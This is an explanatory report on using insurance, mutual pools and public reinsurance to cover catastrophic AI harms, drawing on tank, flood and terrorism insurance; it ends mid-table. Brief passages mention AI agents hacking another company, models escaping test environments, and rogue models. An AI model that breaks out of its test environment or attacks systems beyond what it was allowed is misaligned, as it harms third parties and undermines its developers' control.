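*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses records on about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in Michigan with those in Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds. It measures yearly leaks per 100 sites before and after Michigan's switch. Closed sites are included in the count so that shutting a leaky station lowers a state's leak rate.

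| State | Leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust or close them. But the drop in Michigan's leak rate exceeded Illinois's by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that difference comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

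About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their owners cut the number of tanks per site by 16%, while the number hardly changed in the other two states. Premiums gave these owners a reason to replace tanks early. Replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year sooner cost about $2,700 but could save an owner about $3,300 in premiums that year, compared with nothing under a public fund.

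The other half came from sites that closed. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still open fell by similar amounts in the two states, 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, but different kinds of sites closed. In the early 1990s, the Michigan sites that would close by 2004 had 9.9 leaks a year per 100 sites, compared with 8.1 at those that stayed open. In Illinois, the sites that would close had leaked slightly less often than those that stayed open. Risk-based prices therefore seem to have driven out some of the most dangerous sites.

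### How much of the improvement was due to prices

The study can't show how many owners went without cover. Yin and colleagues relied on officials who believed that essentially everyone complied with the insurance rule. GAO was less confident in 2007, when it recommended that EPA make sure owners kept adequate cover. States now report compliance figures, which EPA (2025) publishes.

Michigan was the only one of the three states that switched, so anything else that changed there at about the same time could have affected the result. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, which gave it more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 0.94 lower. By that measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200.

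The figures also depend on owners reporting their leaks. Private insurers charged more after a leak, which gave owners a reason not to report one. Yin and colleagues think this had little effect, because hiding a leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors would probably find it when the owner sold the site or removed the tank.

What happened before the switch may be a bigger problem. Michigan's fund was already short of money in 1992 and announced that it would stop taking claims after 90 days, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013). The state kept the fund open, but the announcement gave owners a reason to look for old leaks and report them quickly. That could have raised Michigan's starting rate and made the later fall look larger. Michigan also changed its liability and clean-up rules in 1995 and 1996.

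Risk-based prices probably prevented leaks, since owners responded to the premiums' incentives, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the comparison in the nine other states that had since closed their funds to new claims.

### Michigan's return to a public fund

Michigan's advisory board concluded in 2013 that private insurance was acceptable but "not the best method" of protecting the public from leaks. Six of its nine members came from the fuel trade, which stood to gain from a public fund. But the board also had evidence of gaps in private policies. It reprinted a 2011 EPA study of 25 tank policies, 22 of which excluded losses caused by breaking environmental laws. One policy insured a 1961 tank but covered only leaks that began after August 2002.

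The EPA study also described a survey of Michigan tank owners, which only 62 of 556 owners answered. Of the 20 who reported the outcome of a claim, ten said their insurer had paid in full and seven said it had paid nothing. EPA couldn't determine whether private insurance worked well.

In December 2014, a new law created another public fund, which receives the first $20 million raised each year by a fee on fuel sales, as the Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015) explains. If the fund runs short, it pays for the most dangerous leaks first, and the state doesn't have to cover the rest. The deductible is now $2,000 per claim for owners with up to seven tanks and $10,000 for those with more, according to the State of Michigan. Neither figure depends on the age or condition of the tanks, so Michigan has given up most of the price incentive it introduced in 1995.

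Older tanks are becoming a problem elsewhere too. About three-quarters of the country's 530,000 regulated fuel tank systems will be at least 30 years old by 2032, according to EPA (2024). EPA explains on its insurance page that some owners, especially small ones, report trouble finding or renewing insurance, and that many state officials fear having to pay for uninsured leaks. In an Arizona sample of owners with a single site, NEIWPCC (2018) found that 49% paid between $350 and $2,500 a year for insurance, while 5% paid more than $30,000.

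An owner who can't get insurance may close the station safely, but NEIWPCC's *What is in Store for State Underground Storage Tank Programs?* warns that the owner may instead abandon the tank. An abandoned tank can keep leaking after its owner has stopped paying premiums. Similarly, a dangerous AI model could remain in use after its developer closed if other people had copies.

Some states use public money to fill gaps in tank owners' insurance. Arizona helps owners with clean-up costs that their insurance doesn't cover, provided they have met the requirement to prove they can pay (NEIWPCC, 2025). EPA's *State Financial Assurance Funds* reports that state funds across the country have spent about $20 billion on leaking tanks since 2002.

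### How Britain shares the cost of flooded homes

British home insurance normally includes flood damage. As insurers got better at telling which homes were likely to flood, owners in the riskiest areas faced very high premiums or were refused cover. In 2016, the government and the insurance industry launched Flood Re, a reinsurance pool that takes on the flood risk of such homes at a fixed price.

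The homeowner buys an ordinary policy from an insurer. The insurer can pass the flood part of the policy to Flood Re for a price that depends on the home's council tax band, a rough measure of its value, and not on its flood risk. For a contents-only policy on a home in the two lowest bands, the price is £52 a year. It will fall to £25 in April 2027, according to Flood Re (2026). If the home floods, the insurer pays the owner and claims the money back from Flood Re.

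Suppose an insurer covers the contents of two flats in the lowest band. It expects flood claims to average £10 a year for one and £400 for the other. It keeps the first risk and passes the second to Flood Re for £52, leaving Flood Re with an expected loss of £348 a year. Flood Re is designed to take on the worst risks, so these premiums alone couldn't cover its claims.

A levy on all home insurers makes up the difference. In the year to March 2025, Flood Re reported £65.8 million of insurance revenue and £135 million from the levy. Insurers passed it 346,200 policies that year, so it received about £190 in premiums and £390 from the levy per policy. The levy has since risen to £160 million a year, and Flood Re's total cover is now capped at £3.2 billion, according to its solvency report (Flood Re, 2026).

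The cross-subsidy is easy to sustain because so many homes share the cost. If insurers spread £160 million over 20 million policies, each household would pay £8 a year, too little to make many people drop their insurance. A levy on five frontier AI developers would be spread over far fewer low-risk members.

Flood Re leaves out homes built since the start of 2009, so that cheap insurance doesn't encourage developers to build on flood plains. Owners of these homes must pay whatever their insurers charge. Flood Re also doesn't cover commercial risks, according to Insurance Journal, so a shop may struggle to get flood cover while the house next door gets it cheaply.

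No rule forces an insurer to quote for a high-risk home. Flood Re relies on making these customers profitable by letting the insurer pass on the flood risk to it and keep the rest of the policy. This is less coercive than the assigned-risk plans for employers, and the homeowner doesn't have to apply to a special pool.

A fixed price gives neither the owner nor the insurer much reason to protect the home. Flood Re now plans discounts for homes that withstand flooding better and certificates that rate their protection. It also wants to expand a programme that helps owners make their homes more resilient when they repair flood damage.

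The scheme is due to end in 2039, and premiums are then supposed to reflect each home's risk. But the number of policies in the scheme is still rising, and reached about 353,000 in the year to March 2026 (Flood Re, 2026). Unless flood defences improve before 2039, many owners will face the prices that led Britain to create the scheme.

### America's flood debts

In the United States, ordinary home insurance usually excludes floods. The federal government has sold separate cover through the National Flood Insurance Program since 1968, and private insurers handle most of its policies. Flood insurance is mandatory for buyers with a government-backed mortgage in a mapped high-risk area and optional for other homeowners.

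For decades, the programme set prices by broad flood zone and gave discounts to many older homes. It had no levy like Flood Re's to pay for them, so after large hurricanes it borrowed from the US Treasury. Congress cancelled $16 billion of this debt in 2017, but the programme still owed more than $22 billion in 2025. Taxpayers have therefore paid part of the cross-subsidy, and they may have to pay more if the programme can't repay the rest.

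The programme began charging risk-based premiums in October 2021. These depend on each home's distance from water, the kinds of flood it could face and the cost of rebuilding it. New customers pay the full price at once, while federal law limits most yearly increases for existing customers to 18%. At that rate, a family paying $700 a year would need nine increases to reach a risk-based premium of $2,800.

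The number of policies fell from about 5 million in 2021 to about 4.7 million in 2024. That fits with higher prices driving people away, but some households may have switched to private insurers or paid off the mortgage that required cover. The national total also doesn't show whether the households that left were the riskiest. Premiums fell for some homeowners under the new system, so it may have gained low-risk customers while losing high-risk ones.

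Uninsured households take less care when they can hope for disaster aid. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout includes it among the problems that insurance might correct in AI. A developer that expects the government to rescue it after a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one or to buy insurance.

The flood programme also depends on Congress to keep renewing its authority to sell policies. That authority lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, which stopped new sales and could delay house purchases that depended on flood cover.

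### American terrorism cover after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism without charging extra for it. The attacks cost them tens of billions of dollars. Reinsurers then withdrew from the risk, and insurers began to exclude it from commercial policies. Many owners of large buildings were willing to pay for cover, which their lenders often demanded, but couldn't find an insurer that would sell them enough. The main problem was a lack of capacity, as it had been for nuclear power in the 1950s.

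Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' large losses from terrorism and charges them nothing in advance. In return, insurers that sell certain kinds of commercial cover must offer to include terrorism on broadly the same terms as other risks. They can charge extra for it, and most customers can refuse it.

Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums for the relevant kinds of policy last year, and a terrorist attack costs it $700 million this year.

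| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million (20% of last year's premiums) | $200 million | none |
| Remaining $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Total | $300 million | $400 million |

The government pays only if the whole industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything more, so victims would need Congress to act.

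The government can recover its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. For all but the largest attacks, it must collect 140% of what it paid, which would be $560 million in this example. Even businesses that turned down terrorism cover would have to pay the surcharge. It works like the retrospective premium for nuclear reactors, but policyholders across the economy pay it, not just those in the industry that was attacked.

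Insurers must offer building owners terrorism cover, but federal law doesn't ensure that owners can afford it. An insurer can charge far more for a tower in Manhattan than for a warehouse in Iowa. Congress has extended the programme several times, most recently in 2019, when it extended it through the end of 2027.

### Pool Re's premiums in advance

Britain had the same shortage of terrorism cover a decade earlier. An IRA bomb caused enormous damage in the City of London in April 1992, and reinsurers soon stopped covering such attacks. In 1993, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism damage to commercial property.

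Pool Re charges insurers premiums before an attack and invests the money. If a loss exceeds its funds, the Treasury supplies the rest, and Pool Re must repay it over time. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee. In its early decades, Pool Re paid more than £600 million for losses from attacks without needing public money.

Insurers don't have to join Pool Re, but members must offer terrorism cover to commercial property customers who want it. Pool Re was also designed to stop members from choosing which risks to pass on. Otherwise, an insurer could keep the premiums for offices in quiet towns and send Pool Re only the skyscrapers in central London. Flood Re allows this selection because its levy covers the resulting losses.

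Charging in advance has two advantages over the American system. The money is available when victims need it, and premiums can reflect risk, as they did when Pool Re charged more for central London than for rural areas. The American government collects the same percentage surcharge from a shop in a small town as from a likely target, though Congress allowed some adjustments for rural areas and smaller cities. But Pool Re's members have to pay every year for attacks that may never happen.

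The 1993 law that allows the Treasury to support Pool Re has no expiry date. The government presented Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) to Parliament in July.

### When free reinsurance makes insurers careless

Public reinsurance can create moral hazard among insurers as well as their customers. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) found that American insurers diversified their terrorism risks much less than their ordinary property risks.

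The programme's rules help to explain why. Suppose two insurers each cover ten towers worth $100 million apiece and have a $200 million deductible. One insurer's towers are in ten different cities, and each tower has the same small chance of being destroyed in a given year. The other insurer's towers are all in one district, where a single attack would destroy all ten. If that attack is as likely as an attack on any one of the scattered towers, both insurers have the same expected losses.

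The insurer with scattered towers pays for nearly all its losses, because a $100 million claim falls within its deductible. The insurer with towers in one district faces a $1 billion claim but pays only $360 million, and the government pays the other $640 million. Free reinsurance therefore favours the insurer whose customers could all suffer a loss at once. An AI insurer with the same protection would have less reason to avoid covering hundreds of businesses that run on one model.

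Demand could also explain the finding. Businesses in large cities are more likely to want terrorism cover, so an insurer might end up with concentrated risks even without government help. A higher deductible, or a premium that rose with concentration, would reduce the incentive to concentrate risks whichever explanation is right.

### Lack of capacity and an unaffordable price

Buyers may be underinsured because insurers won't sell enough cover even at a price that reflects the risk, or because the cover on sale costs more than buyers can or will pay. Public reinsurance solves the lack of capacity directly, but it solves the problem of unaffordable prices only if someone else pays part of the premium.

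The riskiest of the three AI developers in the earlier example, which has a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, illustrates the difference. It will pay up to $300 million a year for full cover if it can meet the whole loss, but only up to $30 million if it has only $1 billion in assets. Suppose private insurers have no expenses and will sell it at most $1 billion of cover.

| What the government does | Premium for $10 billion of cover | Developer that can pay the whole loss | Developer that owns $1 billion |
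|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not on sale | Buys $1 billion of cover | Uninsured |
| Reinsures the other $9 billion at its expected cost | $200 million | Fully insured | Uninsured |
| Reinsures the other $9 billion for free | $20 million | Fully insured | Fully insured |
| Reinsures at expected cost and makes cover compulsory | $200 million | Fully insured | Pays or closes |

Reinsurance priced at its expected cost is enough to get cover for the richer developer, which wanted it but couldn't find it. The poorer developer still turns down the policy, and a duty on insurers to offer cover, like the one in the American terrorism law, wouldn't change that.

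If cover is compulsory, poorer developers must pay for it or close. Fuel tank owners in Michigan faced that choice after 1995, and the public gained when the owners of leaky tanks replaced them or shut down. But a requirement to buy cover doesn't help if nobody sells it, which is why so many states had created their own tank funds.

Free reinsurance brings the poorer developer into the pool without forcing it to join, but taxpayers then bear $180 million of its expected losses each year. It also leaves the developer with little reason to become safer. Halving its chance of an accident would cut its premium by only $10 million, so it still wouldn't buy the $18 million testing programme from the earlier example.

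## Proposals for compulsory AI pools

AI developers don't yet have a compulsory pool like those for employers and nuclear plants, but lawyers and researchers have proposed several. The proposals differ mainly in who would have to join and how much cover each member would carry.

### Separate pools for finance, healthcare and hiring

Afroze would start with three mutual pools modelled on the shipowners' clubs. The finance pool would cover AI used for trading, lending decisions and fraud detection. The healthcare pool would cover diagnosis, treatment advice and administration, and the human resources pool would cover hiring, performance reviews and workforce management. Each pool would include both the companies that sell AI systems to its sector and the organisations that use them.

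Membership would be compulsory above a set volume of AI use, to prevent adverse selection. For example, an employer that used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year would have to join, as would a vendor whose systems processed more than 100,000 credit applications. A published formula would set each member's contribution based on how much and how safely it used AI, with credit for bias audits and human oversight.

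Suppose the human resources pool charges $2 per decision and takes 25% off for employers that pass a $20,000 outside audit. An employer that makes 50,000 decisions a year saves $25,000, more than the audit costs. One that makes 12,000 decisions saves only $6,000 and has no financial reason to order the audit. Small employers face the same weak incentive in workers' compensation.

A job applicant whom an AI system had unfairly rejected could claim from the pool without proving which company was at fault. The pool might pay a fixed sum based on the seniority of the job, and then try to recover it from any member whose negligence caused the harm. This would help when it is hard to tell who is to blame. Afroze cites SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company that agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a discrimination suit, although landlords had made the final decisions.

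In Afroze's outline, the sector's own pool would pay the first $50 million of a large claim, all the sector pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that.

### Who pays when a pool suspends a member

Afroze would let a pool suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its safety failings. Suppose a vendor of hiring software stops checking for bias, and its pool suspends its cover. Over the next six months, the software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, who are together owed $20 million. The vendor has only $3 million. If the suspension also ends the pool's duty to pay, the applicants can recover at most $3 million.

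Afroze doesn't specify whether a suspended member must stop using its AI or whether the pool must still pay its victims. Legislators could make active membership a condition of operating, as with nuclear plants, so the vendor would have to switch off its software in March. They could also make the pool pay victims first and recover what it can from the vendor, much as shipping treaties stop insurers from refusing to pay victims because an owner breached its policy. The other members would then lose $17 million, so they would have a strong reason to report a suspended vendor that kept trading. Using both rules would leave the fewest victims unpaid.

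Afroze's plan has a similar gap in its early years, because membership would be voluntary at first and the requirement would phase in over several years. Judgment-proof companies would have little reason to join before they had to. The pools' first claims data would then come from unusually careful or wealthy members, and could make the whole sector look safer than it was.

### Where a general-purpose model belongs

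The same general-purpose model can screen job applicants, assess loans and summarise patients' records. Its developer could join the pool for each sector and go through three sets of safety checks. If the developer joined none, the pools' members would have to pay for the model's mistakes and then sue the developer in the ordinary courts. Afroze includes vendors that provide systems to a sector but doesn't say whether that covers a developer whose model a vendor has licensed.

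A shared model also weakens the layer in which the pools help one another. If one faulty update causes $200 million of losses in each of the three sectors, who pays depends on whether the rules treat the losses as three claims or one.

| Who pays | Three claims of $200 million | One claim of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pools | $150 million | $50 million |
| All three pools together | $450 million | $450 million |
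| Reinsurers | none | $100 million |

Either way, the three pools together pay at least $500 million, and there is no unaffected pool to share the loss. Adding pools for other sectors would spread it further only if those sectors used different models.

Some accidents don't belong to any of these sectors. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. The incident prompted several of the bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A pool for hiring, lending or healthcare would have had no reason to cover that attack. Sector pools are better suited to everyday mistakes in known uses than to accidents at frontier developers.

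### A broad, shallow requirement or a narrow, deep one

Trout compares two kinds of compulsory insurance and prefers the narrow one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as infrastructure failures or biological attacks |
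| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including pure captives | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Trout expects several insurers to compete to sell the shallow cover. They would mostly wait for claims before working out accurate prices, and they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Even if it didn't, insurers with only $100 million at stake would do little research on catastrophic AI risk. One insider told Trout that they might set up a working group at best, or give the job to someone who is already busy.

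The narrow requirement would give an insurer more reason to investigate. The riskiest firm in the three-developer example has a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss and owns $1 billion. If it had to carry $2 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $40 million a year. The $18 million testing programme that halves its risk would cut its premium by $20 million and its own expected losses by about $10 million, so the firm would buy it.

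If the three developers paid a flat premium instead, the programme would save the firm only about $16.5 million in total, so the firm would skip the testing. In this example, the requirement makes the firm safer only if the premium reflects its risk.

A $2 billion limit is still far below the possible loss. After a $10 billion accident, the victims would receive $2 billion from the insurer and almost $1 billion from the firm, which leaves about $7 billion unpaid.

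### Why insurers might not sell $2 billion of cover

After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer much more than $500 million, because they have almost no claims data or court rulings to go on, the technology changes quickly, and there would be very few customers. At 8%, a $500 million policy brings in $40 million a year, so one full claim would use up more than 12 years of premiums.

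If nobody sold the required cover, frontier development would have to stop, which Trout doesn't want. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they didn't.

Suppose five frontier developers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, formed a mutual. It would pay an average of $100 million a year in claims and would need $2 billion on hand to survive all but the worst year in 200. At the 5% cost of capital used in earlier examples, each member would pay about $39 million a year before expenses. An ordinary insurer charging 6% to 10% of the limit would charge each developer $120 million to $200 million for the same cover.

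The mutual is cheaper here partly because its members trust their own estimate of the risk. If each developer's true risk were 5%, each would need to pay about $135 million, and a mutual that charged $39 million would soon run out of money. The insurers' high prices may therefore be sensible.

Trout also expects a mutual to do more to prevent accidents. Every member would benefit from safety research that no single developer wants to pay for, and developers could lend the mutual some engineers who understand the technology.

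The joint underwriting association would force ordinary insurers to share the risk, probably at higher premiums. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as a precedent, but its members take part voluntarily. The doctors' associations did compel insurers to take part, but the claims were far smaller. Nobody has shown that a state can make insurers share a $2 billion risk without driving some of them out of other liability insurance.

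Trout and colleagues also call a mutual promising in their July 2026 plan for an AI insurance market. They would have it work closely with ordinary insurers and reinsurers but don't expect those companies to supply most of the capacity. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the plan, but it states that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor an employer's support, so their involvement isn't evidence that either company would join.

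Trout's proposed ban on pure captives would stop the richest developers from staying out of the pool. If three of the five insured themselves, the remaining two would still need $2 billion on hand, and each would pay about $69 million a year instead of $39 million. The rich developers would have reason to object, since their expected losses are only $20 million each. But a captive would be a poor check on its parent. It has no other customers to reassure, so it can accept a lower credit rating if the parent wants to take more risk.

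### Who should be liable

An insurer pays only when its policyholder owes damages. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that premiums would stop tracking risk if the law shielded AI companies from liability. If a new law blocked 90% of claims against the riskiest developer, the developer's premium could fall from $40 million to $4 million even though its models were no safer.

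Trout proposes making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. Victims couldn't sue anyone else, so insurers could put all their capacity behind one company's policy, as they do for nuclear power.

Strict liability matters more when one mutual insures the whole industry. In a negligence case, courts often compare a company's conduct with what its competitors do. If no frontier developer tests for a danger, victims will struggle to prove that skipping the test was careless. The mutual could therefore reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Under strict liability, it would have to pay whether or not the developer was careless, so it would gain from better tests.

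Exclusive liability gives a bank or hospital less reason to supervise the AI agents it uses. Trout responds that users can do less to prevent accidents as AI systems become more autonomous. A developer that has paid victims could also seek a contribution from a careless user, because exclusive liability generally limits only whom victims can sue.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, takes a similar approach. It imposes strict liability on frontier developers for disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Independent businesses that use the models are exempt from this new liability, but victims could still sue them under existing law.

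The bill doesn't require insurance and might interfere with it. One clause cancels any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a developer's liability under the Act. Read literally, that could include an insurance policy. The bill's findings suggest that the clause is aimed at developers' contracts with their customers, but a state that wanted both strict liability and insurance would need to make clear that the clause doesn't apply to insurance.

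### Insurers instead of hired auditors

American officials favour private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Separately, the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

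In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to go easy on them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers check their safety. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay for the harm.

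Supporters of private auditors often point to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests electrical products for the manufacturers that pay it. Weil replies that the organisation earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, which lost money when buildings burned. Having manufacturers pay for the tests works today because their own customers face the danger and want safe products, whereas a rogue AI model may harm a company that never bought it.

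Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but wouldn't have to judge which models were safe. Policies would last a year and cover everything a developer did. A major training run, or a decision to let the public download a model, would trigger a new assessment. If a developer couldn't afford the premium for a risky project, it would have to slow down or change the project, which Weil thinks is the right result.

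Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance casts doubt on this plan, because cyber insurers avoided intrusive checks for fear of losing customers. Developers would choose their insurers as well as their auditors, so insurers might also compete by asking fewer questions. An insurer that underestimates frequent losses soon loses money. But if a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless insurer has about a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim. A single mutual would face less of this competition.

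Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer with $5 billion would lose no more in a $1 trillion catastrophe than in a $10 billion one. Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some direct public oversight. Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as preventing agents from escaping a test environment, make a catastrophe less likely.

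Another danger is that governments will rely on insurers and never develop their own expertise. Trout takes this seriously but notes that private and public rules can support each other. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for laws requiring airbags.

### Developers beyond a mandate's reach

A narrow requirement leaves out smaller developers by design. Other proposals have similar limits. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could build a model that helps people design a virus and still fall below both thresholds.

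If that start-up had to carry $2 billion of cover, it would pay at least $120 million a year at the prices insurers suggested to Trout. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover if their activities were more limited. With a $100 million policy at 8%, the start-up would pay $8 million, but the victims of a $2 billion accident would recover little more than $100 million. A rule based on what a model can do would identify the start-up more reliably, provided somebody tested the model before its release.

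Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to insure. The publisher can't count the users or switch off their copies, so insurers can't base premiums on usage. A publisher could also buy a one-year policy, release its model and then shut down.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would keep a model's publisher liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, but a company that has closed can't pay. Legislators could instead require publishers to buy five years of cover before releasing a model. If the model had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss, the expected claims alone would be about $100 million. Many university groups and small companies couldn't pay that, so the rule would effectively ban them from releasing such models.

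A foreign developer with no American assets could ignore both the insurance requirement and any judgment against it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would put some pressure on the developer's customers instead. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit only if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach. An American bank would then have a reason to ask a foreign developer for proof of insurance, much as a port can ask a tanker, though a criminal who had downloaded the model wouldn't ask for it.

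### Charging members by how much they do

Afroze, Trout and Weil would all make larger users or developers of AI pay more. In a frontier mutual, each lab's share would depend on which activity the mutual measures. Suppose three labs must pay a total of $200 million a year. Lab A has the most customers, while Lab C has few but is training the largest model.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
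| Share of customer use | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of computing power used for training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Premium based on customer use | $120m | $60m | $20m |
| Premium based equally on both | $80m | $60m | $60m |

If premiums were based on use alone, Lab C would pay very little to insure a model that could escape during testing. But training is only a rough guide to danger, and a lab with better safeguards would not pay less under either measure. Weil would also use safety evaluations to set premiums.

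### When rivals insure each other

A mutual's members would agree on prices and safety rules, which antitrust law normally stops competitors from doing. Afroze wants legislators to exempt the pools. Trout argues that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields American insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not from claims that they organised a boycott. The mutual therefore couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. If insurance were compulsory, exclusion could put a rival out of business, so the mutual would need strong safety evidence to defend the decision in court.

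Safety rules could also hurt smaller members without excluding them. A $30 million test would be a minor expense for a lab that earns $30 billion a year but would take half the revenue of one that earns $60 million. Engineers on loan from one lab might also see another's unreleased models.

The nuclear industry had less of this problem when it set up its own inspectors, because most American power companies had regional monopolies. Shipowners do compete, and their mutual insurance clubs have lasted, so rivalry doesn't rule out an AI mutual. But the mutual would need its own inspectors and strict limits on what they could tell members. Trout expects the mutual to be independent enough because no single member would control its board.

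That independence would be hardest to maintain against the largest member. Suppose Lab A, which pays $80 million of the $200 million, ignores repeated safety warnings. If the mutual expelled it, the other two labs would still need $2 billion on hand, which costs roughly $100 million a year, and each would pay half of that instead of 30%. They might prefer to keep Lab A and hope that nothing went wrong.

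The mutual could raise Lab A's premium, press its board to replace its managers, or report it to a regulator, as the nuclear industry's inspectors did with Peach Bottom's owner. If a joint underwriting association had to accept Lab A after the mutual expelled it, the association might have only one policyholder, and ordinary insurers would bear most of a large loss. The mutual's threat to expel Lab A would be credible only if a regulator was willing to stop Lab A from operating without insurance.

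### Whether any law requires AI insurance

As of early December 2026, no American law appears to require frontier developers to insure against harm their models cause. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these concern transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Weil wrote in July that Congress would have to amend the FRONTIER Act to add an insurance requirement. Published summaries of that bill and the main competing bills don't mention one.

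| Proposal | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Private audits, safety plans and incident reports |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testing, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside reviews, safety plans and incident reports |
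| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill) | Product liability for developers and some deployers |

A California bill would make major developers devote a share of their research to safety and have outsiders verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). That could reduce accidents, but it wouldn't set aside money for victims.

The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Greater liability would give a rich developer more reason to buy insurance, but it wouldn't change what a judgment-proof developer would pay to insure against a catastrophe that would already bankrupt it.

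## Proposals for states and investors to carry extreme AI losses

The $2 billion policies that Trout wants frontier developers to carry would pay for only a fifth of a $10 billion accident. Several proposals would have governments or investors cover larger losses, and they differ in how much the riskiest developer would pay for that coverage.

### A state indemnity with a fee for each training run

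*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure AI disasters directly. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. Trout left private insurers out so that the government itself could influence developers.

A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and a survey of experts and developers would estimate how likely they were. The simplest fee is then

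fee = chance of disaster 1 × its damage + chance of disaster 2 × its damage + …

Suppose a training run has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 billion cyberattack and a 0.1% chance of causing a $40 billion power failure. The fee is $50 million plus $40 million, or $90 million. If the developer improves its safeguards and the experts lower their estimate of the chance of a cyberattack to 0.2%, the fee for the next run falls to $60 million.

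Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If fees relied on that answer alone, careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large runs. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds, because they depended on a plant's maximum power output and did not reward its operator for running it carefully. Trout also mentions individualised fees, which would require questions about each developer.

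### How the scoring rule rewards honest answers

Nobody can check the experts' estimates against a long record of AI disasters. Trout would therefore pay them under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

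score for an answer = ln(share who gave it ÷ share the group predicted)

Suppose the agency asks 100 people whether a planned training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and pays $10,000 per point.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 30% | 0.41 | $4,055 |
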